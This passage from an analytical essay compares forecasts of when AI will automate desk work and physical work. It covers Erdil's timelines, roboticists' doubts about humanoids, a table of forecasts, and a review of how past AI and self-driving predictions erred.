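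Erdil estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its long-run rate, it would reach that amount in seven or eight years, but such fast growth usually slows. Revenue at internet companies, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about a tenth as fast.

Erdil also used Moravec's paradox to argue that AI's speed advantage shrinks as it takes on work that people do well. In 2025 he estimated that computers were perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the tasks AI agents do. If the pattern continues, controlling a body should be among the last things AI does faster than people. That fits the results so far on RoboDojo-RC, where the best language model takes about half an hour for each of the hardest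 tasks it completes.

Erdil also doubted that AI could speed up its own progress tenfold through software alone, because research needs chips and real-world data as well as ideas. He expected rapid acceleration only after AI had automated much of the economy, which would then supply more chips and data. On this view, physical automation can't lag far behind the most capable AI, because it helps to produce that AI.

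By November 2026, Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. That is about 15 years sooner than the three-decade timeline discussed in Patel's earlier interview with him, although the two forecasts may not refer to exactly the same thing. Erdil gave roughly a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%.

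Erdil also expects that in 2027, 13 years before full automation, AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple tasks at about human speed. Difficult desk work may account for some of that gap, but the gap is consistent with general, reliable physical work taking much longer to achieve than the first useful skills.

### Why roboticists expect a long road

A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to many roboticists in 2026 and concluded that solving the remaining problems with humanoids would take many years, perhaps decades. The article appeared before the November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, but most of its reasons still apply.

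One problem is the length of real jobs. Assembling kitchen cabinets takes hours, and the robot has to keep track of what it has already done. Physical Intelligence's most recent model had a memory of up to 15 minutes. Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, isn't worried about this because he expects robot companies to build skills that last five to ten minutes and general AI companies to provide the planning.

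If Gervet is right, scaling language models would solve the planning part of the problem without extra robotics research. The reporter doubts that planning and control can be separated completely, because people often change their plan when a small step goes differently than expected. Newer language models can both plan and control the arm, which avoids the separation but makes the robot slow.

Safety depends less on AI, because a humanoid that loses power falls over however capable its software is. The robot maker 1X plans to put humanoids in homes by the end of 2026, but won't let families with young children take part in its testing program. Installation is also expensive. A robot's price has usually been well under half the total cost of putting it to work.

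Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. But his experience comes from projects in which people did all the research. In the earlier bottleneck example, the software speed-up of 3.2 times would cut ten years to about three, and the hardware speed-up of 1.4 times would cut it to about seven. Seven years is probably the closer estimate for deployment, because much of the time goes into finding out how a machine fails in real use.

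### The forecasts compared

| Forecast and date | Desk work | Physical work | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, individual tasks, 2023 | AI writes a good research paper in 2042 | A robot wires a house in 2040 | Physical task comes first |
| Grace and colleagues, all work, 2023 | Every task in 2047, including physical ones | Every occupation in 2116, including desk jobs | 69 years, but not between desk and physical work |
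| Brooks, 2024 | None | A deployed robot usually takes at least ten years | Counted from a laboratory demonstration |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI takes over AI research in 2027 | Robot production expands rapidly in 2028 | About a year |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI directs human workers | Self-reproducing factories come later | No length given |
| Understanding AI, about September 2026 | None | Humanoids need many years, perhaps decades | None given |
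| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | No separate date | None given |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI research fully automated in 2027, slightly more likely than not | No separate date | None given |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 20% chance of AI better than any expert before 2029 | Laundry at human speed in 2027; full automation of work in 2040 | None given |

Surveys are good at showing how much experts disagree and how fast their views change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, for example, the forecast date for machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) tracks such changes more closely by surveying computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month.

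Asking forecasters only when robots will do a job doesn't show how long they expect robots to lag behind AI models that can do a researcher's work. Someone who answers 2045 might expect slow progress in robotics, or might expect researcher-level models to arrive in 2043 and robots to follow two years later. A better question would specify when the models arrive. For example, if AI can do all of a robotics researcher's desk work at the start of 2028, when will a robot be able to wire a house for less than an electrician charges? It would make sense to ask roboticists and manufacturers as well as AI researchers, who may know little about factories.

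### Whether errors about software apply to robots

In results published in October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

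| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualized | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
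| Effect on GDP and employment | Nothing large yet (most forecasters) | Nothing large yet |

Forecasters' errors were largest for tests that run entirely on a computer and smaller for changes that depend on customers and employers. Robots depend both on what computers can do and on customers and employers, so it would be a mistake to bring every robot forecast forward as much as the mathematics forecasts.

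The best-known forecasts about robots were too optimistic. In 2015, Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driver's license four and a half years later. In 2016, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. Ten years after that promise, nobody can buy a fully self-driving car, and Waymo's taxis operate only in certain cities. Company leaders were also too optimistic about software, but by a year at most.

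One of Todd's own mistakes probably does apply to robots. He underestimated small gains at low scores, where going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A robot that fails 95% of the time can look hopeless even when it needs only a few improvements to work. Language models' success rate on Ember-0 doubled in two months, which few people would have predicted from the first score.

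The same reasoning is less helpful for the step from 95% to 99.9%, where robots start to be useful to warehouses and testing takes the longest. Forecasts of when a robot will first do a job are therefore more likely to be too late than forecasts of when robots will do it everywhere. Folding laundry will be an early test, since respondents to the 2023 survey expected robots to do it by about 2033 and Erdil expects them to do it at human speed in 2027.
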